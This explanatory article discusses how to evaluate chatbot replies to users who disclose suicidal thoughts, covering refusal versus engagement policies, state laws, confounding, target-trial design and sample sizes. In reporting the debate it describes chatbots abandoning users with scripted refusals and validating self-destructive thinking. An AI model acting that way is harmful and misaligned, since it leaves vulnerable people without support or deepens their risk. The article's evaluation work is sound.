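# Refusing or Engaging: How to Evaluate Chatbot Responses to Users in Suicidal Crisis

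## Background: what chatbots are asked to do when a user is suicidal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants, but many people also use them to talk about their mental health. Some of these people tell the chatbot about suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of suicide with intent or a plan. Companies have chosen different ways for their chatbots to respond, clinicians disagree about which is right, and there is little direct evidence on which leaves people safer.

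Suppose a woman tells a chatbot one night that she has been thinking about killing herself and has told nobody. In a scripted refusal, the chatbot replies that it can't discuss this and gives her the number of a crisis line, a phone, text or chat service where trained people help callers in crisis. If she writes again, it repeats the same reply. In sustained engagement, the chatbot keeps talking with her, and might thank her for saying so and ask whether she is safe tonight. It may do this with or without a referral, which is any advice to contact a person or service outside the conversation. If it suggests the crisis line, it keeps talking with her whether or not she calls.

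Her message is a disclosure. The chatbot's response policy is the rule that determines how it answers from that message to the end of the conversation. The first reply is weak evidence of the policy, because *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that current chatbots reacted to a disclosure in nearly the same way but differed widely once the user declined help.

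### Refusing information and refusing to talk

If the woman went on to ask for instructions, everyone in this debate would want the chatbot to withhold them. The clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside told the psychiatrist Allen Frances in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that keeping people away from the means of suicide is among the most effective forms of prevention. The disagreement is about the rest of the conversation. A chatbot can decline to give the information and still talk about why she asked for it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes roughly this approach, where the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and responds cautiously to whatever it can safely answer.

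Anyone who counts "refusals" in chat logs therefore has to separate refusals to give information from refusals to talk. This is hard because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, even in an earlier chat. OpenAI addresses this by having a separate model write short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can draw on for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises.

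### How many people disclose

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal gave a figure of 1.2 million people, which corresponds to 0.15% of about 800 million users. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same percentage to the 900 million users that ChatGPT cites and arrived at over 1.35 million people a week. A month later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) gave the number as more than a million weekly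 users. The increase from 1.2 to 1.35 million reflects growth in the number of users and is not evidence that a larger share of them are suicidal.

These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate a good deal. Rarity also makes it hard to identify the right users. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of the users who disclose suicidal thoughts and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 of a million users disclosed such thoughts, it would flag 1,350 of them and 9,985 users who had not, so only about 12% of the flagged users would have disclosed. An evaluator who used this detector to recruit participants or select chat records would mostly be studying people who had disclosed no suicidal thoughts.

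The user percentage also excludes people who have suicidal thoughts without explicit planning or intent, and people who confide in another company's product. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may return in different weeks.

### What laws require and what products do

California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. An operator may let such a chatbot engage with users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation. People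 injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It is unclear which products the act covers. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts companion products such as Replika and Character.ai with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". But the act does not exempt general-use models by name, and a chatbot that remembers its users and talks warmly to them might well meet the definition.

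The act is also unclear about what a chatbot must do after the referral. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many referral notifications they issued, though this count will not show how many people contacted a crisis line. They must also report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". On a broad reading, that phrase favours the scripted refusal. On a narrow reading, it covers only content that encourages or assists suicide, so a chatbot may give the referral and keep talking. A cautious legal department has some reason to prefer the broad reading.

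Eleven other states have passed similar laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's and Hawaii's are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis or mental health resources. Oregon's law is unusual in also covering what happens after the first reply. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the provider must use clinical best practices to determine what "additional intervention" the chatbot offers.

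The rules are still changing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific state bills introduced in 2026. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that in October New York added a law for minors that bars, among other things, chatbot designs that encourage self-harm. Technology companies have been trying to shape the state rules to exempt some of their key products, according to McQue (2026) in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

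Within these limits, companies have made different choices. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the public policies of six developers as of February 2026. Nearly all provided crisis resources. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's was to offer empathy and calming exercises along with directions to professional care. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases directly to a human supporter.

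*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that OpenAI introduced in May 2026. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then aims to review the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice without any chat details.

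The feature works only if the user has set it up beforehand, and NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user during sign-up. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who believe they are a burden on others will readily nominate someone. If Lockman is right, users who enrol differ from those who do not in a way that affects their risk, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. OpenAI also promises to alert the parents of teenage users, but testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

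### The case for handing off and the case for staying

Speaking of Suicide quotes Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, as saying that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients", because their strong tendency to validate what users tell them can deepen self-destructive thinking. Frances also objects that companies have a financial incentive not to fix this, since a safer chatbot would be less agreeable and people would use it less.

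Whiteside takes a milder view in the interview with Frances, saying that chatbots should act as "bridges" that create a moment of connection and then guide the person to human support, more firmly the more distressed the person is. Whiteside worries about dependence too, and describes scripts that suicidal people share online for creating an AI "therapist" instructed never to refer them to anyone else.

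This kind of early hand-off is very different from a scripted refusal. Whiteside wants the chatbot to offer to connect a person in acute crisis with 988, the American crisis line, and to share ways to lower stress while the person is on the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that current chatbots do not provide this connection. On this view, displaying a phone number is not enough either.

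Freedenthal argues that chatbots should stay in the conversation, because treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy, and a person who has found the courage to mention it may take a refusal as rejection. Freedenthal would rather people talk with ChatGPT than with nobody, provided developers can train it never to encourage or assist suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation when it could have helped effectively abandons the user, which may itself be harmful. They also list reasons why a referral may not lead to help. Some people do not know that crisis lines exist, and others avoid them for fear of the police or of being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

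Both camps want AI companies to pay for human help. Freedenthal wants them to employ professionals who can take over when a user intends to act soon, and Whiteside wants them to fund crisis services so that people are ready to take direct hand-offs. The camps' disagreement is largely factual and concerns what a suicidal person does after each kind of reply. Freedenthal's case is strong if sustained engagement makes it easier to tell a friend or call a crisis line, while Frances's is strong if engagement replaces that call. The case for a scripted refusal likewise depends on whether it prompts a call or ends the only conversation the person was willing to have.

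Expert opinion alone will not settle this. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin toss.

### Why single cases cannot settle it

Claiming that a chatbot's response made someone safer means comparing what happened to that person with what would have happened to them on the same night if the chatbot had given the other response. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so every evaluation method estimates it from what happened to other people.

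Families have sued several AI companies, alleging that chatbots led to or supported a relative's suicide. The content of a particular conversation may be strong evidence for or against such a claim, but a death after a chat is weak evidence by itself, because some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reasoned that if about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and 10% of them use ChatGPT, then about 1,500 users die by suicide each week. The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 deaths a year lowers this to about 1,400, and not all of these people will have mentioned suicide to the chatbot. Similarly, a study cited by Speaking of Suicide found that roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before. That is nearly 5,000 deaths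 a year, but few people would conclude from this number that the appointments were to blame.

It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot helped when a user credits it with keeping them alive. The user may be right, but most people in a suicidal crisis survive it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated three or four deaths over a couple of years for every hundred people at high risk. Survival is therefore likely after a scripted refusal too, and people who died after a supportive conversation cannot report that it failed.

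A larger sample does not remove the problem if the groups differ from the start. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something affects both which response people receive and how they fare. Severity is the obvious candidate here. Suppose 10,000 users disclose suicidal thoughts. Of these, 2,000 are at high risk, each with a 4% chance of a suicide attempt in the next month, and 8,000 are at low risk, each with a 0.5% chance. The chatbot's reply makes no difference to these chances, but it gives the scripted refusal to 80% of the high-risk users and only 20% of the low-risk users.

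| Response received | High-risk users | Low-risk users | Attempts | Share who attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted refusal | 1,600 | 1,600 | 72 | 2.3% |
| Sustained engagement | 400 | 6,400 | 48 | 0.7% |

An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that refusing to talk triples the risk, although in this example it has no effect on risk. The opposite error is also possible. If the people who ignore the referral and keep typing are the most distressed, long conversations will look dangerous even where they are harmless.

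Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who receives which response. If the same 10,000 users were assigned by coin toss, each group would contain about 1,000 people at high risk and 4,000 at low risk. About 60 people in each group would make an attempt, and the false difference would disappear. The groups would also tend to match on everything the analyst never thought to measure, which adjusting existing records cannot guarantee. With about 60 attempts in each group, chance could still produce a misleading difference. The result is also an average, so a response that is better for the group as a whole may still be worse for some of the people in it.

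## Defining the responses to compare and the people they are compared on

Evaluators must define each response exactly before they can randomly assign people to responses. "Refuse" and "engage" are too vague for this, as an experiment with eight language models shows. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave the models social media posts that disclosed suicidal ideation or self-harm. They used another language model to judge whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or recommending inaccurate resources.

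When the researchers told the models that a post expressed suicidal ideation, some models refused less often but gave more faulty replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies to Reddit posts that failed to engage fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A response protocol that clinicians helped write worked much better. It reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. These results are a language model's ratings of text and don't directly measure what happens to people, but they suggest that a trial of "engagement" could find harm only because it tested a bad version.

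### Four response policies

A useful comparison needs at least four policies.

| Policy | First reply to a disclosure | If the user keeps talking about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted refusal | Declines to discuss suicide and gives a crisis line number | Repeats the same reply |
| Referral, then ordinary service | Responds supportively and gives the number | Answers in its usual way and does not repeat the referral |
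| Engagement with referral | Responds supportively and gives the number | Keeps talking, asks what would stop the user from calling, and responds to that reason |
| Engagement without referral | Responds supportively | Keeps talking but does not suggest outside help |

A barrier reduction intervention asks what would stop the user from calling. An evaluator can specify it precisely with if-then rules, as Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) did when they built the tool in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. Current chatbots hardly ever ask about barriers. Nepal and colleagues examined 8,818 replies that urged a simulated user to seek outside help after the user had declined it, and only 2.0% asked about barriers. An evaluator who wants to study this policy will probably have to build it, because existing chat records contain so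 few examples.

Engagement without referral is also missing from current products. All 2,550 conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran included a referral, and state laws now require companion chatbots to provide one. The policy is still worth defining because comparing it with engagement with referral would show what the referral and the questions about barriers add to the conversation.

The policy has to cover everything the user sees. Under Anthropic's protocol for its chatbot Claude, the Claude website displays a banner with crisis services when it detects suicidal thoughts, while Claude itself stays supportive and encourages the user to contact other people. A tester who reads only Claude's words might record no referral even though the user had one on the screen. Nepal and colleagues accessed the chatbots through programming interfaces, which leave out the instructions and safety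 layers that consumer apps may add.

All four policies must withhold harmful information in the same way. If only some did, a difference in suicide attempts might reflect access to that information rather than the conversation itself. The chatbot may still reveal harmful information despite the rule, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to do so. The evaluator should count these failures against the policy in use, since they would also happen in ordinary use.

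### Why the whole conversation is the unit

Randomisation should cover the whole conversation, not only the first reply, because the differences between chatbots mostly appear later. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of times a chatbot recommends outside help again after the user declines it, by having a simulated user decline up to ten times. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the user then changed the subject to medieval history, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to the referral in 1.3% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%. A written policy should therefore state how often the chatbot repeats the referral, what it does when the subject changes, and whether it mentions the disclosure the next day.

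The same refusal may affect someone who discloses suicidal thoughts in a first conversation differently from someone who has confided in the chatbot for six months. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals about refusals and interviewed 16 of them. One user who thought of ChatGPT as a friend said that being refused felt like losing one. Another preferred blunt refusals to polite changes of subject because they were easier to recognise. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but the first is a good reason to record how long each person has been confiding in the chatbot.

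"Referral, then ordinary service" might feel like a refusal to some users, so the evaluator should name policies after what the chatbot does and measure separately how people experience them.

### Why severity groups need separate answers

An average can hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose 9,000 people disclose a passive wish to be dead and 1,000 disclose an intention to act. If engagement lowers the risk of an attempt from 0.5% to 0.4% in the larger group and raises it from 4% to 4.9% in the smaller one, it prevents nine attempts and causes nine. The average effect is zero, but the right policy differs between the groups.

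Psychiatric hospitalization may also affect some patients differently from others. Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, analysed 196,610 emergency and urgent care visits by American veterans with suicidal ideation or a recent attempt. About 12% made an attempt in the following year, whether or not the hospital had admitted them, so the average alone would suggest that admission made no difference. But among those who had made an attempt within the past day, admission was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on diagnosis. The researchers found no association for most patients with ideation alone. Doctors chose whom to admit, so confounding may explain part of this pattern.

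Nepal and colleagues used three levels of disclosure that would also suit a trial: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and thoughts with some intent to act. These levels describe what a person has said, which is only a rough guide to their risk. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation.

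This movement makes it important to assign people to severity groups before the chatbot replies. A chatbot that keeps talking might ask the woman from the earlier example whether she has a plan and learn that she does, while one that refuses to talk would never find out. If the evaluator classified people by the most serious thing they said in the conversation, the chatbot that kept talking would appear to have more high-risk users because it asked.

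### When the follow-up clock starts

Follow-up should start when the user makes the disclosure, which is also when the evaluator checks eligibility and assigns the policy. These three steps coincide almost automatically in a randomised trial, but an analyst using existing records has to choose the time of each and can easily choose badly.

Suppose an analyst counts people as "engaged" only if they exchanged at least 20 messages with the chatbot after disclosing. Someone who left after three messages and made an attempt that night would not count as engaged, even though the chatbot was following the engagement policy. The engaged group would include only people who made no attempt before the 20th message. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) call such a period "immortal time" in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, because the design means that nobody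 in the group can have the outcome during it.

The distortion can be large. In one analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning treated patients had the outcome at little more than half the rate of the others. When the researchers aligned the starting points as a trial would, the ratio was 1.12, which is consistent with the results of the actual trial and with no benefit.

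Including long-standing users causes a related problem. Hansford and colleagues describe an observational study in which women already taking hormone therapy had less heart disease, and a later randomised trial in which starting the therapy increased the risk. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in the observational study. Similarly, people who have discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot for a year are those who survived the year and chose to continue. A study can reduce this problem by including only people who have not recently disclosed suicidal thoughts and following them from their next disclosure.

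### The target trial

A target trial is the hypothetical randomised trial that an analysis tries to imitate. Writing one down is useful even if nobody will ever run it, because the evaluator must then make the decisions that "refuse or engage" leaves open. The 90-day periods below are illustrative.

| Component | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who disclose suicidal ideation to the chatbot and have not done so in the previous 90 days. People who say they are already making an attempt are excluded and receive emergency instructions |
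| Assignment | At random to one of the four policies when the disclosure arrives, separately within each severity group. The person stays on that policy in later conversations |
| Follow-up | From the disclosure until day 90, whether or not the person keeps using the chatbot |
| Outcome | Any suicide attempt, fatal or not, which researchers look for in the same way in every group |
| Contrast | The difference in 90-day risk between two policies, overall and within each severity group |

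The comparison includes everyone under the policy they were assigned, even people who close the app after one reply. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. It suits a company choosing a policy, because the company controls how its chatbot behaves but not how long people stay. A per-protocol effect is the effect if everyone followed the assigned policy throughout, for example by not moving to a rival chatbot after a refusal.

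*The Ideal Trial* (Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin, 2026) warns that writing the target trial around the available data can change the question. For example, a company that records only clicks on a crisis line link could write a target trial with clicks as the outcome and imitate it very well, without learning whether anyone was safer. The paper recommends first describing an ideal trial, with a representative sample, perfect adherence, no missing data and no measurement error, and then considering how the target trial departs from it. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) adds that no analysis of existing records can reproduce random assignment, however carefully it follows the plan.

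### The effect in symbols

Each person i has two potential outcomes. Yᵢ(engage) is 1 if they would attempt suicide within 90 days under engagement with referral, and 0 if they would not. Yᵢ(refuse) is the same outcome under the scripted refusal. The effect on that person of engaging rather than refusing is Yᵢ(engage) − Yᵢ(refuse). One of these two terms is always an unobserved counterfactual.

The average effect is

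E[Y(engage) − Y(refuse)],

where E means the average over everyone eligible. A value of −0.002 would mean two fewer people making an attempt for every thousand who disclose. The average effect within a severity group x is

E[Y(engage) − Y(refuse) | X = x],

where X is severity at the time of the disclosure. Random assignment lets the evaluator estimate both averages by subtracting the share of people who made an attempt under one policy from the share under the other.

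This notation relies on two assumptions, which *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* (Hesser, 2020) sets out for online treatments. The first is that a person's outcome does not depend on which policy other people receive, which could fail if a policy sent so many people to a crisis line that waiting times grew. The second is that each policy has only one version. Chatbot updates could violate this assumption, since Nepal and colleagues found that the newer version persisted less in all five pairs they compared. A trial would need to use the same version throughout.

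### How much engagement would have to help

A simple model shows how a policy's effect on calls to a crisis line combines with its effect on the person directly:

risk = b(1 + d)(1 − ur).

Here b is the baseline risk of an attempt, without any effect from the chatbot or the crisis line. The direct effect d is the proportion by which the conversation or refusal itself changes that risk, so d = −0.05 means a 5% reduction and d = 0.05 means a 5% increase. Uptake u is the share of people who then use the crisis line, and r is the proportion by which using it reduces their risk.

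The formula averages the risk over people who use the crisis line and people who do not. After the chatbot's direct effect, the risk is b(1 + d). A share u of people then use the crisis line, which lowers their risk to b(1 + d)(1 − r). The remaining share, 1 − u, stay at b(1 + d).

The following values are assumptions chosen for illustration: b = 1% and r = 0.3. Suppose the scripted refusal leads 16% of people to use the crisis line and has no direct effect. The risk is then 1% × (1 − 0.16 × 0.3) = 0.952%. Suppose engagement leads only 10% to use it, perhaps because people feel they already have someone to talk to. Without a direct effect the risk would be 0.970%. To match the refusal, engagement needs

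1 + d = 0.952 / 0.970 ≈ 0.981,

so the conversation itself must cut risk by about 1.9%.

This threshold is low because most people do not call under either policy. Losing six percentage points of uptake leads to only 1.8 more attempts per 10,000 people. Likewise, if the conversation had no direct effect, a refusal that directly raised risk by about 1.9% would lose its whole advantage. If the crisis line had no effect, uptake would not matter. If it were twice as effective, with r = 0.6, engagement would need to cut risk by 3.8%.

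The answer reverses if engagement makes people more likely to call, which is what asking about barriers is meant to do. In this table, uptake after a refusal stays at 16%.

| Uptake under engagement | Risk if the conversation has no direct effect | Direct effect at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000% | −4.8% |
| 10% | 0.970% | −1.9% |
| 16% | 0.952% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.925% | +2.9% |
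| 40% | 0.880% | +8.2% |

With uptake at 25%, engagement would still be the better response even if the conversation itself raised risk by 2%. Trials of referrals can measure uptake, and research on crisis lines can help estimate r. The conversation's direct effect is much harder to measure, and it is what Frances and Freedenthal disagree about most.

Assuming that d is zero to avoid the difficulty would be a mistake. Hesser describes a standard method that makes a similar assumption. In a trial of an online treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, 55% of the people offered a particular component reached it. The effect of the offer was 0.42 standard deviations, and the estimated effect on those who reached the component was 0.76, roughly 0.42 divided by 0.55. This calculation is valid only if the offer had no effect on the people who never took it up. Hesser notes that the assumption could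 fail if missing the treatment demoralised them. Freedenthal worries that a scripted refusal will demoralise people who do not call.

In the model, callers also have the same average risk as everyone who discloses. Suppose instead that 20% of people have a 4% risk and the other 80% have a 0.25% risk, so the average is still 1%. If the 16% who call all come from the low-risk group, the overall risk falls only to 0.988%. If they all come from the high-risk group, it falls to 0.808%. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the true figure may be closer to 0.988%. A policy that persuaded a few high-risk people to call could therefore lower the overall risk more than one that persuaded more people in total.

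A single r also cannot represent differences in how much the crisis line helps different callers. People who call only after a long conversation with the chatbot may benefit less than those who call at once, or more if the conversation has prepared them to talk. The formula has no separate term for help from friends, family or a therapist, so any change in that help has to be included in d. This matters most over longer periods. If someone came to rely on the chatbot and gradually stopped confiding in other people, d might be negative in the first week and positive six months later.

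## Choosing outcomes and working out how many people are needed

The target trial counts suicide attempts, but these are rare and usually can't be seen in the chat, so evaluators are tempted to measure something easier. Outcomes that are easier to collect are generally worse measures of safety.

### Deaths, attempts and emergency care

Death by suicide is the most important outcome, but very few trials are large enough to compare deaths between groups. The review *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* found only one study that reported deaths by suicide, and none of its participants died by suicide during the year of follow-up. Zero deaths in both groups is very weak evidence that two policies are equally safe.

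Suicide attempts are the best main outcome for most evaluations, because they are serious and more common than deaths. The evaluator should define them in advance, since the definition can change the result. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon et al., 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care, an offer of care management, or an offer of online training in four coping skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing. People offered the skills training had a 29% higher rate of self-harm than people in usual care, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 64%. When the researchers also counted certain injuries and poisonings not originally labelled as self-harm in health records, the increase fell to 17% and the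 interval included no difference.

Emergency visits are harder to interpret because some people go to hospital after an attempt and others go instead of making one. A policy that persuades people to seek help could therefore raise the number of visits while lowering risk, so visits for self-inflicted injuries need to be counted separately from visits by people asking for help.

### Suicidal thoughts and distress

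Two questionnaires are commonly used to measure suicidal ideation. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) grades the severity of ideation from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan). The Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS) has five questions about how often the thoughts come, how controllable and distressing they are, how close the person has come to an attempt, and how much the thoughts interfere with daily life. According to the trial protocol *Treating repetitive suicidal intrusions using eye movements*, the SIDAS takes 30 to 60 seconds to complete, and a score above 21 out of 50 indicates high risk.

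SIDAS covers the past month. If an evaluator sent it the morning after a disclosure, the answers would mostly reflect the weeks before the chatbot replied, so day 30 is a better time to send it.

Some people also conceal suicidal thoughts. *Intervention among Suicidal Men* (Hunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) cites an audit of 157 suicidal patients in which up to two-thirds had denied such thoughts when last asked, yet half died by suicide within two days. The audit covered patients already known to be suicidal, so it does not show how often a denial is false in general. In a chatbot trial, the policies could change how honestly people answer. Someone who has learned that mentioning suicide brings a scripted refusal might deny suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire in the same app. Asking outside the app, in the same way for every group, would be safer.

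Distress at the end of the chat is a proximal outcome, which is measured during or just after the contact. Distal outcomes are measured days to years later. End-of-chat ratings are cheap to collect, but they suit this comparison badly because a user who closes the app after a refusal will probably not leave one. Most ratings would therefore come from users whose chatbot continued the conversation.

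### Crisis line use, return visits and satisfaction

Uptake of a crisis line shows that a referral led to contact with a person, but not that the contact helped. It also doesn't count a user who phones her sister instead.

Return visits to the chatbot are even less informative. A user may come back because the last conversation helped or because she has stopped talking to anyone else. Return visits are therefore a poor measure of safety, though a tempting one because companies already track them for commercial reasons.

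The end of a conversation is just as ambiguous. If the woman from the earlier example stops replying after 12 messages, she may feel better, she may have called someone, or she may have decided that talking is useless. In the trial of outpatients, people who would all look like "non-users" in a chat log had different risks of self-harm. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* reports that the risk was lowest among people who actively declined the programmes, intermediate among those who never responded, and highest among those who started but stopped within three months. People sorted themselves into these groups, so stopping did not necessarily raise anyone's risk. But an evaluator should record a silent ending as unknown and contact the person later to find out what happened.

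Satisfaction comes last among the outcomes. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. Of these callers, 97.7% said that the call had helped, but 40.8% had since had thoughts of killing themselves. These thoughts had returned in 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them at the time of the call and 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely to. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly by how likely callers had been to act. The callers may well have been right that the call helped, but satisfaction can't be used to compare policies when nearly everyone is satisfied.

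### How many people each outcome needs

Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people expected to have the outcome under each policy. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall in attempts from 2% to 1.6%, the formula gives

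n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.015744) / 0.004² ≈ 17,319.

| Outcome | Assumed rates | People per group | Expected events in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within a year | 0.1% and 0.08% | 352,479 | about 630 |
| Suicide attempt during follow-up | 2% and 1.6% | 17,319 | about 620 |
| Crisis line use | 16% and 20% | 1,443 | about 520 |

The last column shows why the trials differ so much in size. Each needs several hundred events, and deaths accumulate very slowly. The assumed death rate is realistic for a group at raised risk. In the outpatient trial, 45 of 18,644 people died by suicide over 18 months, or about 0.16% a year.

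A one-fifth reduction in attempts may be too much to expect from a change in how a chatbot replies. Detecting a one-tenth reduction, from 2% to 1.8%, would take about 73,000 people per group. Comparing all four policies with one another takes six tests. Dividing the 5% significance level among them would raise the number of people needed per group to detect a one-fifth reduction from 17,319 to about 26,700.

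In the model from the previous section, a drop in crisis line use from 16% to 10% raised the risk of an attempt only from 0.952% to 0.970%. A trial would need about 490 people per group to detect the difference in crisis line use, but about 4.6 million per group to detect the resulting difference in attempts.

Recruiting people at higher risk reduces the number needed. *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* calculated a need for only 41 people per group, assuming that therapy would halve the attempt rate from 40% to 20%. It also used a one-sided test, which requires fewer people. The formula above would give 79 per group. Few chatbot users will be at such high risk, and an ethics committee may be reluctant to let a trial randomise those who are.

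An evaluator should plan a trial to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision. Health system leaders told Simon and colleagues that they were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it could cut suicide attempts from about 4% to 3%. The trial protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, therefore specified 90% power to detect a one-quarter reduction, which required 6,500 people per group. Even a trial of this size left considerable uncertainty. Care management had no statistically significant effect on self-harm, and the confidence interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase.

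OpenAI's estimate of more than a million users a week suggests that a large company could find enough people for a trial with suicide attempts as the outcome, but finding out what happened to them afterwards would be harder.

### When a better score hides a worse outcome

A surrogate outcome stands in for one that is too rare or too slow to measure. In *Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?*, Links, Heisel and Quastel say suicidal ideation can be used this way only if the treatment changes ideation and that change leads to fewer suicides. They found only modest evidence that ideation meets these conditions, and only for older people.

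Ideation and intent predict later behaviour. In a meta-analysis of C-SSRS studies, John Mann and colleagues found that each extra point of severity was associated with 46% higher odds of a later non-fatal attempt. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) found that, among crisis line callers, intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality (thoughts, plans or attempts). This is some reason to prefer a question about intent to a general rating of distress.

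But prediction meets only part of the standard. People with worse scores may be at higher risk even if a treatment that improves the score does nothing about the cause of that risk. Treatments that reduce ideation also need to reduce attempts, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

*Drugs Associated with More Suicidal Ideations* (Robertson and Allison, 2009) found that drugs with more reports of suicidal ideation in an American database of side effects also had more reports of attempts. Such reports are weak evidence, because the illness a drug treats could cause both ideation and attempts. The meta-analysis *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality* found that individual therapy reduced ideation and cut attempts by 25%. Group therapy reduced ideation by a similar amount, but its effect on attempts could have been anything from a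 60% reduction to more than a doubling.

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of psychotropic medications on suicide and self-injury*, combined hundreds of randomised trials and found that psychiatric medication lowered the odds of suicidal ideation by 15% but raised the odds of a suicide attempt by 25%. The increase in attempts was only just statistically significant, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and about half the clinical samples excluded people at risk. These results don't show that medication generally causes attempts, but researchers clearly cannot assume that a fall in ideation will bring a fall in attempts.

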